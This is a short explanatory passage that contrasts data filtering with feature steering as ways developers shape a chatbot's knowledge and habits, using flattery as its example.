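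| (f) | The developer can adjust the steering or switch it off. |

A sound account can be almost as short:

Data filtering removes some of the text that a chatbot would otherwise learn from during training. A chatbot trained without medical text will have little medical knowledge, although it may still be able to use a medical leaflet that you give it. Filtering is less dependable against a habit such as flattery, which a chatbot can learn from many kinds of text. With feature steering, the developer changes some of a trained chatbot's internal calculations while it is writing, for example to make flattery less likely. The developer can adjust this change or switch it off. The chatbot keeps its ability to flatter, and the change may affect its other answers too.
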